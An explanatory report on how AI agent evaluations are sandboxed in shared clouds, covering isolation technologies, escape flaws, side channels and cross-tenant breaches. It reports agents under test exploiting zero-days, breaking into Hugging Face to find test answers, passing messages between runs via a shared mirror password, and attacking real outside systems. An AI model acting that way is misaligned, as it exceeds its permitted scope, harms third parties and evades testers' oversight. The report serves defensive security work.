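# Shared clouds and third-party code as weak points in AI agent testing

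## What does an AI agent test run on, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run commands, read files or open web pages, and chooses each next step based on the result. An agent evaluation gives the agent a task that takes many steps, so that testers can measure its abilities or observe its behavior. AI developers, government institutes and specialist companies run these tests before a model is released. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems.

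Testers often rent their machines, share internal services among many tests, and build on outsiders' code. They run the agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine running code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents under test had still acted against real organisations outside the sandbox.

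### Why the safeguards are off

Released models usually come with classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, but tests of hacking ability commonly run without them. In its technical report on the July 2026 break-in by its agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI explains that it wants to estimate a model's maximal ability so that it can design the safeguards a release will need. If a filter blocks an attempt, the tester can't tell whether the model could have succeeded. A filter that works during the test may also fail later, when more people try to get around it.

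AISI switches the developers' filters off for the same reason, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls such settings common practice in tests of frontier models. With the filters off, only the agent's training, its instructions and the environment can limit how it affects the outside world.

The environment needs working tools, because a tester who wants to know whether a model's attack would work has to let the model try it. OpenAI's research environment therefore gave agents a shell (a text interface for running commands), the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install packages, which are ready-made software components. Packages come from public registries on the internet, so even a simple task may need some kind of network connection. AISI gave agents full internet access in its cyber tests, partly so that they could download their own tools and partly because a human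 attacker would have the same access.

According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a 2025 announcement of software for confining agents, it is hard to predict which tools a model will need during a long task. The announcement adds that some existing sandboxes ran Python code securely but cut the agent off from files or the internet. Each addition that makes a test more realistic also gives the agent another component it could try to exploit.

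### One run, from start to score

In a hypothetical test, a developer wants to know whether its new model can find a flaw in a small web server and exploit it to read a secret string. University researchers wrote the dummy server, the task description and the script that checks the answer, and published them together as a benchmark. The developer has downloaded the benchmark and rents computing from a compute provider, a company that hires out machines or managed environments for running code.

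The run begins in the harness, the software that gives the agent its task and tools, records what it does and scores the result. The harness requests a new sandbox from the provider's control plane, the management systems that create, configure and connect customers' workloads. At the compute provider Modal, one of a fleet of scheduling servers then picks a worker machine with free capacity and contacts it directly to create the sandbox, according to *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, by Modal engineers Weld and Adams. Modal runs millions of sandboxes a day, and in a demonstration it created a million in under a minute.

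The customer does not choose the machine. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, the US standards institute's reference text, describe a pool of resources that the provider assigns and reassigns among many customers, who generally neither control nor know the exact location. Each customer of such a shared service is a tenant. (Inside a single company the word can also mean one team among several that share machines.)

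On the chosen physical host, a program called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines and keeps them apart. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every other program. The virtual machine holds a container, a confined group of processes that shares the virtual machine's kernel with any other containers there. Some tests instead run containers directly on the host's kernel. *Multi-tenancy*, a guide from the makers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, rates this as a weaker boundary than a virtual machine.

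The model gets its task and replies with a first command. The harness runs that command in the container and returns the output to the model. Inspect, AISI's open-source harness, stays outside the container and sends commands in. Hawk, the nonprofit METR's system for running evaluations, is divided the same way. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the trusted program outside the sandbox makes every call to the model and has open internet access, while the sandbox holds no key to the model and starts with its network closed. The trusted program can also run commands and read files in every container, whatever the network rules. An agent that took control of it would gain all of this access, and AISI has said that it is considering the risk of sandboxed agents attacking Inspect's own code.

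When the agent later needs a software package, the container requests it from a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores public software so that test machines don't have to connect to the internet. Any other outgoing connection goes through a network gateway, which allows some destinations and blocks the rest. Engineers use the word egress for outgoing traffic and the routes it can leave by. Finally, the agent submits a string, and the harness compares it with the answer in the benchmark, records a score and has the sandbox deleted.

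| Layer | Who usually controls it | What its failure would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark code | Its authors write it; the tester picks the version | The answers and the score; also outsiders, if the task is faulty or points at a real address |
| Harness | The tester, often with open-source software | Model access, test records, scores and every sandbox it manages |
| Container | The tester configures it; others write the software that runs it | The kernel underneath and the other containers on it |
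| Virtual machine | The provider runs the hypervisor; the tester often runs the system inside | The physical host and other tenants' virtual machines |
| Physical host | The compute provider | Every workload on that machine |
| Control plane | The compute provider, or the tester if it runs its own cluster | The power to create, change or connect workloads across the service |
| Package mirror | The tester runs it; a software company often wrote it | Stored credentials, the packages that other runs install, and a route to the internet |
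| Network gateway | The tester sets the rules; the provider often supplies the machinery | Anyone on the internet |

The benchmark matters for security because it affects how hard an agent tries to get past the other layers. In a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks drive models towards more transgressive methods, although some of its agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

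How much the customer controls depends on what it rents. In Mell and Grance's scheme, a customer who rents bare infrastructure controls the operating system, the storage and the applications, and perhaps a few network settings such as a firewall. A customer who rents a managed platform controls the applications and perhaps some settings of the environment around them. The Linux news site LWN reported an argument by the kernel developer James Bottomley that providers prefer virtual machines to containers because the kernel then becomes the tenant's responsibility. Someone has to keep each kernel up to date, and a tester's contract for "sandboxes" does not make it obvious who.

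The same question arises for every other program in the stack. A known flaw normally has a CVE, a public identifier for one software vulnerability, and the software's maker has usually issued a fix, but whoever runs the software has to install it. Inspect checks that the tester's copy of Docker, a common container system, is new enough to support the features Inspect needs, but AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for this part of Inspect, leaves security updates for Docker and the host to the user. A zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it, has no fix to install. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited zero-days in the package mirror, which OpenAI ran using software written by the company JFrog, and a Linux kernel flaw with a recently published CVE.

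### Shared machines, shared services and other people's applications

A test run on a shared machine depends on the isolation between its workload and those of other customers. An escape occurs when code crosses from the test's container or virtual machine into the host or another workload. On a rented platform, usually only the provider can fix the flaw that allowed the escape. Testers can avoid most of this dependence by renting whole machines.

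Renting whole machines does not isolate test runs that share a service. Two runs may sit on separate hosts, in separate virtual machines, and still use the same package mirror with the same password. OpenAI had set up many of its research workloads this way, and agents in unconnected runs used the shared password to leave each other messages on the mirror. No other cloud customer was involved. The Kubernetes guide gives a similar warning about tenants with their own machines: the cluster's management interface usually remains shared, and a skilled attacker may be able to move through the cluster to workloads on other machines. The tester can fix the problem of a shared service by giving each run its own credential, restricting what the service accepts, or not using the service.

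An agent with a route to the internet can also reach any application that others have published there. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents took over a test application that a Modal customer had put online without requiring a login. They ran code inside that customer's container and used it as a relay. Modal told OpenAI that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way", and nothing in OpenAI's account contradicts that. The weak point was the application. Modal's isolation between customers did not protect it from the internet, and it would have been just as exposed on any other cloud or on a privately run machine. Its publisher could have required a login, and OpenAI could have closed the agents' route to it.

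### Leaving without an escape

These incidents are often not escapes, though public discussion tends to call them that. AISI's case is the clearest example. Its agents ran inside virtual machines that kept them away from the institute's other systems. This sandbox worked as designed, and none of the agents tried to break out. But in 10 of 122 runs, agents used the internet connection AISI had given them to take actions outside the scope of the test. They took 19 such actions in all, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project.

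A tester can also give a model internet access by mistake. OpenAI (2026), in a notice about tests by outside partners, reported that the security company Irregular had told models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had given it to them. One model then attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. OpenAI says the incident involved no sophisticated sandbox escape and no zero-day.

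A tester can easily put a sandbox online by mistake. By default, Inspect generates a Docker configuration with the network off. A custom configuration, even one written only to add memory or a second container, replaces the generated one entirely. Docker's own default is a network with outbound internet access, so the sandbox is online unless the tester switches the network off again. AISI warns about this in its manual. METR's Hawk rejects some contradictory settings, such as a configuration that marks one service as offline on an internal network while giving another service on that network internet access.

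A sandbox with no direct internet access can still have an indirect route to the internet. OpenAI's workloads had no direct access in July, but they could reach a package mirror that did, and the company concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach and exploit shared services. Limiting agents to a list of approved destinations also leaves a gap. METR warns in its documentation that even its tightly controlled networks do not stop an agent from sending data to a host on the list, such as a package index that accepts uploads. "No internet access" can therefore describe quite different arrangements, and a tester who wants to rely on the phrase has to know which systems the sandbox can reach and what those systems can reach in turn.

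### When the customer's own workload is the attacker

Cloud providers have long planned for hostile customers. Google Cloud advises operators of shared clusters to isolate tenants, which limits the damage a compromised or malicious tenant can do to the cluster and to other tenants. *Tenant Isolation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives stronger advice for services where customers manage their own workloads directly on a shared cluster. It says the operator should assume that these customers run untrusted code, and will probably need strict network rules and stronger sandboxes. Both sets of guidance are meant to protect the provider and other tenants from a dangerous tenant.

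An agent test fits this picture badly because the tenant is the tester, who is honest and has a contract and a reputation to protect. The possible attacker is a process that the tester deliberately started inside its own account, with the filters off and instructions to break into something. The provider's isolation still matters, but it surrounds the account as a whole. Inside the account, the agent may find the tester's harness, mirror, credentials and other test runs, which the provider has no particular reason to defend from the tester's own code. Systems beyond the gateway belong to third parties who have no agreement with the tester or the provider.

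The agent's aims also differ from a criminal's. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete the task, and OpenAI found that its agents were searching for solutions online. The valuable thing to such an attacker is the answer to the test, so anyone who might hold a copy is a target. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

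Ordinary cloud practice also encourages testers to trust their own runs too much. The Kubernetes guide distinguishes "soft" sharing, among teams that have some trust in one another, from "hard" sharing, among tenants that have none. If agents may attack whatever they can reach, their test runs should be separated as in hard sharing. But soft sharing, including a common password for the package mirror, can seem safe because all the runs belong to the same company. In August 2025, AISI was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but it was already researching defences against models that might deliberately attack their sandboxes.

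## What keeps cloud customers apart, and how has it failed?

A program needs the kernel to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, and its requests to the kernel are called system calls. The technologies that separate workloads in a cloud differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls and how much of the host's code an attacker can reach. In an agent test, these differences affect the risk to other customers on a shared machine and to the tester's own runs.

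### Five ways to separate two workloads

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles every system call. It tracks which files, processes and network connections each container may see, limits each container's memory and processor time, and can refuse some system calls. A program called a container runtime sets up these controls before the workload starts. Docker and many Kubernetes systems use a runtime called runc.

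Two containers on one machine therefore share a kernel, a runtime and the hardware. One serious flaw in the kernel or runtime, or one careless setting, can be enough for an escape. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, describe a workload confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a rival design to promote, but AWS takes a similar view. In its bulletin on three runc flaws, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), AWS states that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to separate customers. Containers remain popular because they start quickly, run at nearly full speed and use little memory beyond what the workload needs.

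gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and imitates Linux. When a process in the container asks for its own identification number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and replies, and the host's kernel takes no part. Other requests do need something from the host, and for those the Sentry makes its own system calls from a restricted list. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, a comparison of five products, counted 84 permitted calls on that list. Docker's default filter allows 361 without conditions.

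To escape from gVisor, an attacker normally has to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. But a flaw in the software that launches containers could cause it to start one without gVisor. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the manual for a gVisor service on Google's managed Kubernetes, also warns that storage drivers and other services outside the sandbox need their own protection. A flaw in a privileged storage driver could expose the whole machine.

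According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the second kernel doesn't slow processor work or ordinary memory access, but it can greatly slow programs that make many small system calls. Most of the guide's tests used an older method of intercepting calls, which has by far the highest overhead, so they overstate the slowdown for current users. In a post for gVisor (2021), engineers at the Chinese financial-technology company Ant reported an overhead below 1% for 70% of their applications and below 3% for another 25%. Ant had tuned gVisor for its own workloads, and a tester who installs it unmodified may not do as well. Compatibility can be a bigger problem than speed. A workload can't use a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks, and a task about exploiting the real Linux kernel makes little sense on an imitation.

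A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine that usually runs one workload. It has its own Linux kernel, so the workload's system calls stay inside the microVM. When that kernel needs a disk or a network card, the processor passes control to the hypervisor, which supplies a simulated device. Firecracker, AWS's microVM software, offers very few simulated devices, and AWS lists a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. An attacker who already controls the microVM's kernel still needs a flaw in Firecracker or in the host's virtualization code to break out. Firecracker runs inside another sandbox, called the jailer, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its filter permits only 55 system calls.

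This separation can add little overhead. According to *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of a paper on the system, a microVM starts in about 100 milliseconds and adds about 3 megabytes of memory, and each host machine runs hundreds or thousands of them. The summary lists slow disk access as the main weakness at that time. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but say that they have high overhead, because each one reserves resources and boots a complete kernel. The Firecracker figures show that the hypervisor's share of this overhead can be very small, though the workload and its kernel need additional memory.

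A full virtual machine uses the same kind of boundary but simulates more hardware, so it can run more operating systems and use more kinds of device. The extra code gives an attacker more places to look for a flaw and uses more memory. According to the summary, QEMU, a long-established program for running full virtual machines, has an overhead of 131 megabytes, while Cloud Hypervisor, a newer program with more features than Firecracker, needs 13.

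With a dedicated host, the customer rents the whole physical machine, so an escape reaches only that customer's workloads unless the attacker can continue through the provider's network, shared storage or control plane. The customer pays for the machine even when it is partly idle. A dedicated host protects other customers better than it protects the tests from each other, since fifty runs in ordinary containers on it still share one kernel. A tester can combine the two approaches by running microVMs on a dedicated host.

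| Technology | What two workloads still share | What must normally fail for an escape | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel, runtime, hardware | The kernel, the runtime or a setting | Broad, through the host's driver |
| Container behind gVisor | Host kernel (reached through the Sentry), hardware | The Sentry, then the host kernel | Selected NVIDIA models and drivers |
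| Firecracker microVM | Host virtualization code, hardware | Firecracker or the virtualization code, then often the jailer | No direct access |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor, hardware | The hypervisor or a simulated device | One or more GPUs assigned to the machine |
| Dedicated host | Provider's network, storage and control plane | One of those services, for an attacker to reach another customer | Direct |

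### GPUs weaken the separation

The GPU column differs so much because a graphics processor needs a large, privileged driver. A container that uses an NVIDIA GPU sends commands to NVIDIA's driver inside the host's kernel, so a flaw in the driver can undo the separation. Edera, which sells an isolation product, complains in *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* that the host loads four of NVIDIA's kernel modules on every machine in a cluster, even those that never run a GPU job.

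gVisor can't replace this driver with an imitation, because the real device has to do the work. It forwards a restricted set of commands instead. Google Cloud says that its service still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel but does not mitigate every flaw in NVIDIA's driver. It also advises against time-sharing, in which several workloads take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them. On a gVisor mailing list, Liu (2023) explained that gVisor adds no hardware-level isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver configures.

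A virtual machine can avoid much of this sharing by having a whole GPU to itself, which is called passthrough. The driver then runs inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* documents this for Kata, software that places containers inside small virtual machines. Cloud Hypervisor supports passthrough but Firecracker does not, according to *Firecracker vs Cloud Hypervisor* by the hosting company Northflank. A tester who wants both a microVM and a GPU therefore has fewer products to choose from, and each GPU can serve only one sandbox at a time.

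Many agent tests can avoid the problem because the model runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs only an ordinary processor. The exceptions are tests in which the agent trains or runs models, as in evaluations of AI research ability.

### The record of published flaws

Researchers have found serious flaws in each of the main kinds of isolation software. The table lists the best-known cases with their scores on CVSS, the industry's severity scale from 0 to 10. The runc scores from November 2025 and all the 2026 scores use a newer version of the scale, so small differences between older and newer scores mean little.

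| Flaw | Software | Disclosed | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | runc | February 2019 | 8.6 | Versions after 1.0-rc6 |
| CVE-2024-21626 | runc | January 2024 | 8.6 | 1.1.12 |
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881 | runc | November 2025 | 7.3 each | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
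| CVE-2025-22224, CVE-2025-22225, CVE-2025-22226 | VMware ESXi and desktop products | March 2025 | 9.3, 8.2, 7.1 | Patches of 4 March 2025 |
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker | April 2026 | 8.7 | 1.14.4, 1.15.1 |
| CVE-2026-45782 | Cloud Hypervisor | May 2026 | 8.9 | 51.2, 52.0 |

The 2019 runc flaw let a malicious container take control of the host. Microsoft still had a vulnerable copy in one of its container services in 2021, when researchers used it in an attack they named Azurescape. The January 2024 flaw, known as Leaky Vessels, let a crafted container reach the host's files. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) confirmed this in the US government's vulnerability database. AWS had patched packages ready the day it published its bulletin, *CVE-2024-21626* (2024). According to gVisor's *TPU Support*, gVisor mitigates the flaw because the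 application uses the version of the relevant system call in gVisor's second kernel, and the filter around the Sentry blocks the dangerous form of the call to the host.

Each of the three runc flaws of November 2025 allowed a full escape from the container. Two affected every known version and the third nearly every version. In the public notice *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) explains that the maintainers had known one of these attacks was possible and had discussed it at conferences. They were working on a broader defence when other researchers reported the flaw. The maintainers warned software vendors privately on 16 October and published the fixes on 5 November. They also found similar flaws in two other runtimes, youki and crun.

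All three attacks depend on how a container is configured when it starts, so they mainly threaten people who run container images from unknown sources. This can include testers who download a benchmark with ready-made images. It usually doesn't include an agent that only has a shell in a running container and cannot start new ones. Sarai adds that the score of 7.3 is for runc alone, and that Docker or Kubernetes would probably score much higher. OODA Loop's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers*, a news brief from the time, mentions no active exploitation.

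Fixes for runc reached users at different times. AWS reported no risk between its customers, but some customers used containers to separate their own workloads, and how long they waited depended on the service. New tasks on one managed container service received the fix automatically after 5 November, while some machine-learning services received it only from 25 November. Ubuntu declined to add the fixes to the standard runc package in its 24.04 release because the changes were too intrusive, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov. Docker's own packages included them.

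Runtimes depend on other software that has flaws too. In June 2026 AWS published a bulletin on five flaws in containerd, a program that manages containers and calls a runtime such as runc to start them. According to AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin*, one flaw let a crafted image use up memory until containerd crashed, which disrupted every container on the machine. This denial of service would interrupt every test on the host, though it would not let code escape its container.

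The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. The security company Wiz found both toolkit flaws in the table, and each let a crafted container image escape to the host. AI companies are more likely than other cloud customers to install this toolkit, so the flaws are especially relevant to them. Like the runc flaws, they require the victim to run an image an attacker has prepared.

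Virtual machines have failed as well. In March 2025, Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine them to reach the host. Agents often have administrator rights in their sandboxes, so this requirement would do little to protect a tester. The case also shows that attackers use virtual machine escapes outside the laboratory.

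In 2026, flaws were also disclosed in the newer microVM programs Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call one Firecracker flaw a potential escape because it corrupts memory in the Firecracker process, but nobody has published a complete attack. A second Firecracker flaw, CVE-2026-1386 (score 6.0), let attackers overwrite files on the host through the jailer. The study presents these two as Firecracker's first published escape-class flaws, although its history of Firecracker includes a potential escape from before 2021. Cloud Hypervisor's developers warned that the flaw in their program could lead to a full escape in the default configuration.

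Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are both written in Rust, a programming language that AWS chose for Firecracker because it prevents many memory errors. CVE-2026-5747 and CVE-2026-45782 are nevertheless memory errors. Programmers can bypass some of Rust's checks, and they often have to when writing code that manages virtual hardware.

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* and found that current models can exploit some known container weaknesses.

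### Leaks without an escape

Two workloads can stay inside their boundaries and still affect the same hardware. Someone running one workload may be able to infer the other's secrets by measuring how it changes a shared processor's timing or stored state. Security researchers call this a side channel.

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) studied this risk on Amazon's cloud in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*. For a few dollars, they had about a 40% chance of getting their own virtual machine placed on the same physical machine as a chosen target. From there they could estimate the target's activity. Providers have since changed how they place and separate virtual machines, so the figure does not apply to current clouds. But the study showed that an attacker might be able to choose which customer to share a physical machine with, which makes the other side channels more serious.

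GPUs can also leak data between users. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs did not clear a small area of fast memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left behind. On an AMD GPU, the researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs, which most AI developers use. An attacker needs to run code on the same GPU as the victim, so giving each tenant a whole GPU and clearing its memory before the next tenant arrives prevents the attack.

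VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, let code in a virtual machine read memory from the host program running that machine. It worked on AMD's Zen processors and an older Intel generation. On one AMD processor, it leaked about 32 bytes per second, which is too slow to copy a large dataset but fast enough to steal an encryption key. Linux developers released a fix that slows most workloads by about 1%.

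A second kernel, such as gVisor's, does not stop attacks through shared hardware. gVisor's developers say that a sandboxed program uses the processor directly, much as it would in a virtual machine, so the host or the hardware has to prevent attacks on the processor. gVisor's *Resource Model* adds that several sandboxes may share the host's memory for the same file, which can allow side channels. Google Cloud's gVisor service controls which workloads may run on the same processor core at once. On some vulnerable machine types, it also turns off the feature that lets one core run two threads, and customers still pay for the idle capacity. A dedicated host keeps other customers off the processor, but the tester's own runs can still share it.

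An agent in a sandbox can also learn facts about the host from ordinary system information, without timing measurements. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks for such leaks in each of five products. Two microVM products revealed nothing about the host, a third revealed the processor model, and gVisor revealed the total memory and the machine's model name. The container product failed ten checks, exposing details that included the serial numbers of the host's disks. Such details give an agent no control over the host, but it can learn from them what kind of machine it is on, and they can help it recognise the same machine later.

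### Comparing five AI sandboxes

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of AI agents' working environments and found almost no tests of one isolation design against another on a shared benchmark. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attempted such a comparison. They installed five products for running AI-written code on one rented physical server, using the default settings. They took some measures by running probes inside the sandboxes and others by reading source code, security advisories and release histories.

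| Product | Isolation software | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | CVEs in 24 months (escape-class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) |
| e2b | Firecracker | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) |
| microsandbox | libkrun, another microVM program | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) |
| Daytona | runc | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) |

The study examined the threat from untrusted code on an operator's own infrastructure, which is close to the situation of someone testing an agent. It left out attacks by one tenant on another, side channels and attacks on the control plane, so its results do not show how safe a cloud customer is from other tenants. It also included no exploit attempts.

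The kernel features column counts features that attackers have used in past exploits and that code in the sandbox could still reach. Arrakis does slightly worse here than the container product, partly because it lets programs inside the sandbox use the processor's virtualization functions. In a microVM, however, the sandbox's own kernel handles most requests to use these features. An attacker who exploits one may gain control of the microVM but would still have to break through the hypervisor, so the same count represents a greater danger in a container.

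Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several of Docker's normal protections, so its results are not typical of all containers. The researchers examined seven extra layers of Linux protection and found that an operator would have to change Daytona's source code to add five of them. A carefully configured runc container would probably do better, although it would still share the host's kernel.

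Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine the measures into one ranking. gVisor did best on escape resistance by their criteria, with few reachable features and no escape-class flaw in the 24 months to May 2026. The microVM products let an operator add more protective layers, and two of those products leaked nothing about the host. A tester has to decide which of these properties matters most for the planned test.

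### Why CVE counts mislead

The product with the fewest CVEs isn't necessarily the safest choice, because someone has to look for a flaw before it can receive a CVE. In this comparison, microsandbox has the fewest because libkrun, which it relies on, has none. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of libkrun's security and no sign that its developers use fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. They left libkrun out of their CVE ranking because the lack of CVEs may only mean that few people have looked for flaws.

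Cloud Hypervisor shows how much the record of known flaws depends on how people search for them. Its developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the component that contained the May 2026 flaw, but their automated checks only confirmed that these programs could be built and never ran them. An outside researcher from the Qubes OS security team found the flaw in a manual audit. Without that audit, Cloud Hypervisor would have looked safer in the table even though the flaw was still there.

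A program's CVE count also depends on its size and age. At the time of the study, runc had about 310,000 lines of code and was almost 11 years old, while libkrun had 72,000 lines and was less than six. Larger programs have more room for mistakes, and more people have looked for flaws in older and more popular ones. The type of flaw can be more informative than the total. Of the 16 CVEs in runc's history, 13 are escapes, and the three from November 2025 resemble at least three earlier ones, which suggests a persistent difficulty in runc's design.

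Projects also follow different rules for reporting flaws. The Linux kernel received about 3,500 CVEs in the same 24 months, compared with 11 for all five isolation programs together. Kernel developers assign CVEs after fixes have shipped, so the total for a past month can keep growing. In a recount six weeks later, the number for May 2025 had risen from 28 to 86. gVisor's developers usually publish a fix long before the CVE. For four recent flaws, the fix came out between 165 and 458 days earlier, so users who updated regularly had it before the flaw appeared in any count.

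Severity scores for the same flaw can differ. A Cloud Hypervisor flaw from 2026 that could expose files on the host has a score of 7.2 in one official record and 9.1 in another. The two records differ on whether an attacker needs local access.

The CVE counts for isolation software also leave out flaws in the host's kernel. A container is exposed to any of these flaws that an ordinary program can trigger. gVisor stops programs from reaching most of them, and a microVM usually confines the damage to its own kernel. The count of four CVEs in runc therefore understates how much more exposed a container is than a microVM.

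The time a fix took to reach people running these products varied more than the time the original developers took to publish it. The makers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always published a fix on the same day as the flaw. But in late May 2026, arrakis still installed a Cloud Hypervisor version it had adopted 471 days earlier, and had missed 12 releases. The self-hosted version of e2b had kept the same default copy of Firecracker for 399 days and lacked the April fix. Daytona, which had the weakest boundary of the five, was up to date because Docker supplied its copy of runc. Customers of e2b's hosted service cannot tell from public information which version of Firecracker separates them.

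## Have cloud customers reached one another's data?

Since 2021, security researchers with ordinary accounts on large cloud services have several times got from their own workloads to systems that held other customers' data. They reported the flaws to the providers, and no provider or researcher has reported a criminal using them. The cases matter for agent tests because an agent also starts with permission to run code inside one customer's workload.

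### Two failures in Microsoft's cloud

Cosmos DB is a database service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Each account has a primary key, a long-lived password that lets its holder read, change and delete everything in the account's databases. In August 2021 Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, researchers at the security company Wiz, obtained other customers' primary keys by exploiting a chain of flaws they named ChaosDB.

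The researchers started from a notebook feature, which let customers write and run code beside their data. Each notebook ran in a container, and Microsoft relied on firewall rules to keep it away from internal systems. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, Microsoft had put those rules inside the customer's container. A configuration mistake gave the researchers administrator rights there, so they could delete the rules. An internal service then gave them 25 certificates and their private keys, which Microsoft's systems used to prove their identity to one another. With these, the researchers logged in to the software that managed the regional cluster. It listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, including other customers', along with encrypted primary keys that one of the certificates could decrypt. Another certificate worked in several regions and could be used directly from the internet.

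Microsoft switched off the notebook feature within 48 hours of the report, according to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, the first public account. The company confirmed that the flaw had affected several thousand customers and told more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to replace their primary keys.

Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about who else was at risk. Microsoft warned only the customers whose keys the researchers might have exposed during about a week of work. Wiz believed the flaw had been exploitable for at least several months, possibly years, and urged every customer to take precautions. According to NetSec.news' *CISA*, Microsoft said the flaw affected only accounts with the notebook feature on. But from February 2021 every new account had the feature on by default for at least three days, so a customer could have been at risk without opening a notebook.

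Microsoft said in its *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) that its investigation indicated that neither outsiders nor the Wiz researchers had accessed customer data through the flaw. This assurance does not cover the keys that Wiz had taken, and a stolen key keeps working until the customer replaces it.

The second case, Azurescape, involved Azure Container Instances, which runs customers' containers on machines that Microsoft manages. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* explains that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks first broke out of their container through the 2019 runc flaw, which was possible because Microsoft's copy of runc dated from October 2016. But Microsoft had given each customer a separate virtual machine in case of escapes, and the researchers found no other customers' containers on theirs.

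The researchers got further by using a misplaced access token. When a customer asked to run a command in a container, a management service passed the request to the customer's machine along with its own token, which the machine did not need. Anyone with the token could run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that controlled the cluster. About 100 customer workloads ran there. The researchers later found a second way to get the same access, because the management service accepted an address from the customer's machine without checking it. Microsoft fixed both problems. The researchers' first attempt had failed because Microsoft had already fixed an older Kubernetes flaw in the same service.

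In *Coordinated Disclosure of Vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021), Microsoft reported finding no unauthorised access to customer data. It notified customers on the same clusters as the researchers and advised them to revoke privileged credentials they had put on the platform before 31 August 2021. Unit 42 gave the same advice to all users of the service, although it knew of no real attack. Neither company said how long the flaws had existed.

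### Why AI hosting carries more risk

A company that hosts AI models has to run material that strangers upload, much of which can contain code. It can't stop doing this the way a database company can remove a notebook feature, because running uploaded models is its product.

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but the file that stores them can also contain code. Many models are saved in pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when a program opens them. Datasets saved in this format carry the same risk. Some hosts accept containers that hold the customer's own program, and training services have to run the customer's training code. An attacker with an account on such a platform can run code there without exploiting any flaw.

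Hugging Face considered banning pickle files but kept supporting them because so many people use them. It scans the files, labels dangerous ones and promotes a safer format, Safetensors. The labels warn users, but they did not stop the platform itself from running a dangerous file when Wiz examined it. Hugging Face has also had to strengthen the separation around the areas where models run. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, announced that it was working with Hugging Face and adding support for three tools that inspect model files.

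Some uploaded model files behave like attacks. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary, about 20% of the models flagged in one search of Hugging Face opened a connection that could let an outsider control the user's device. Many of the flagged files seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them as tests.

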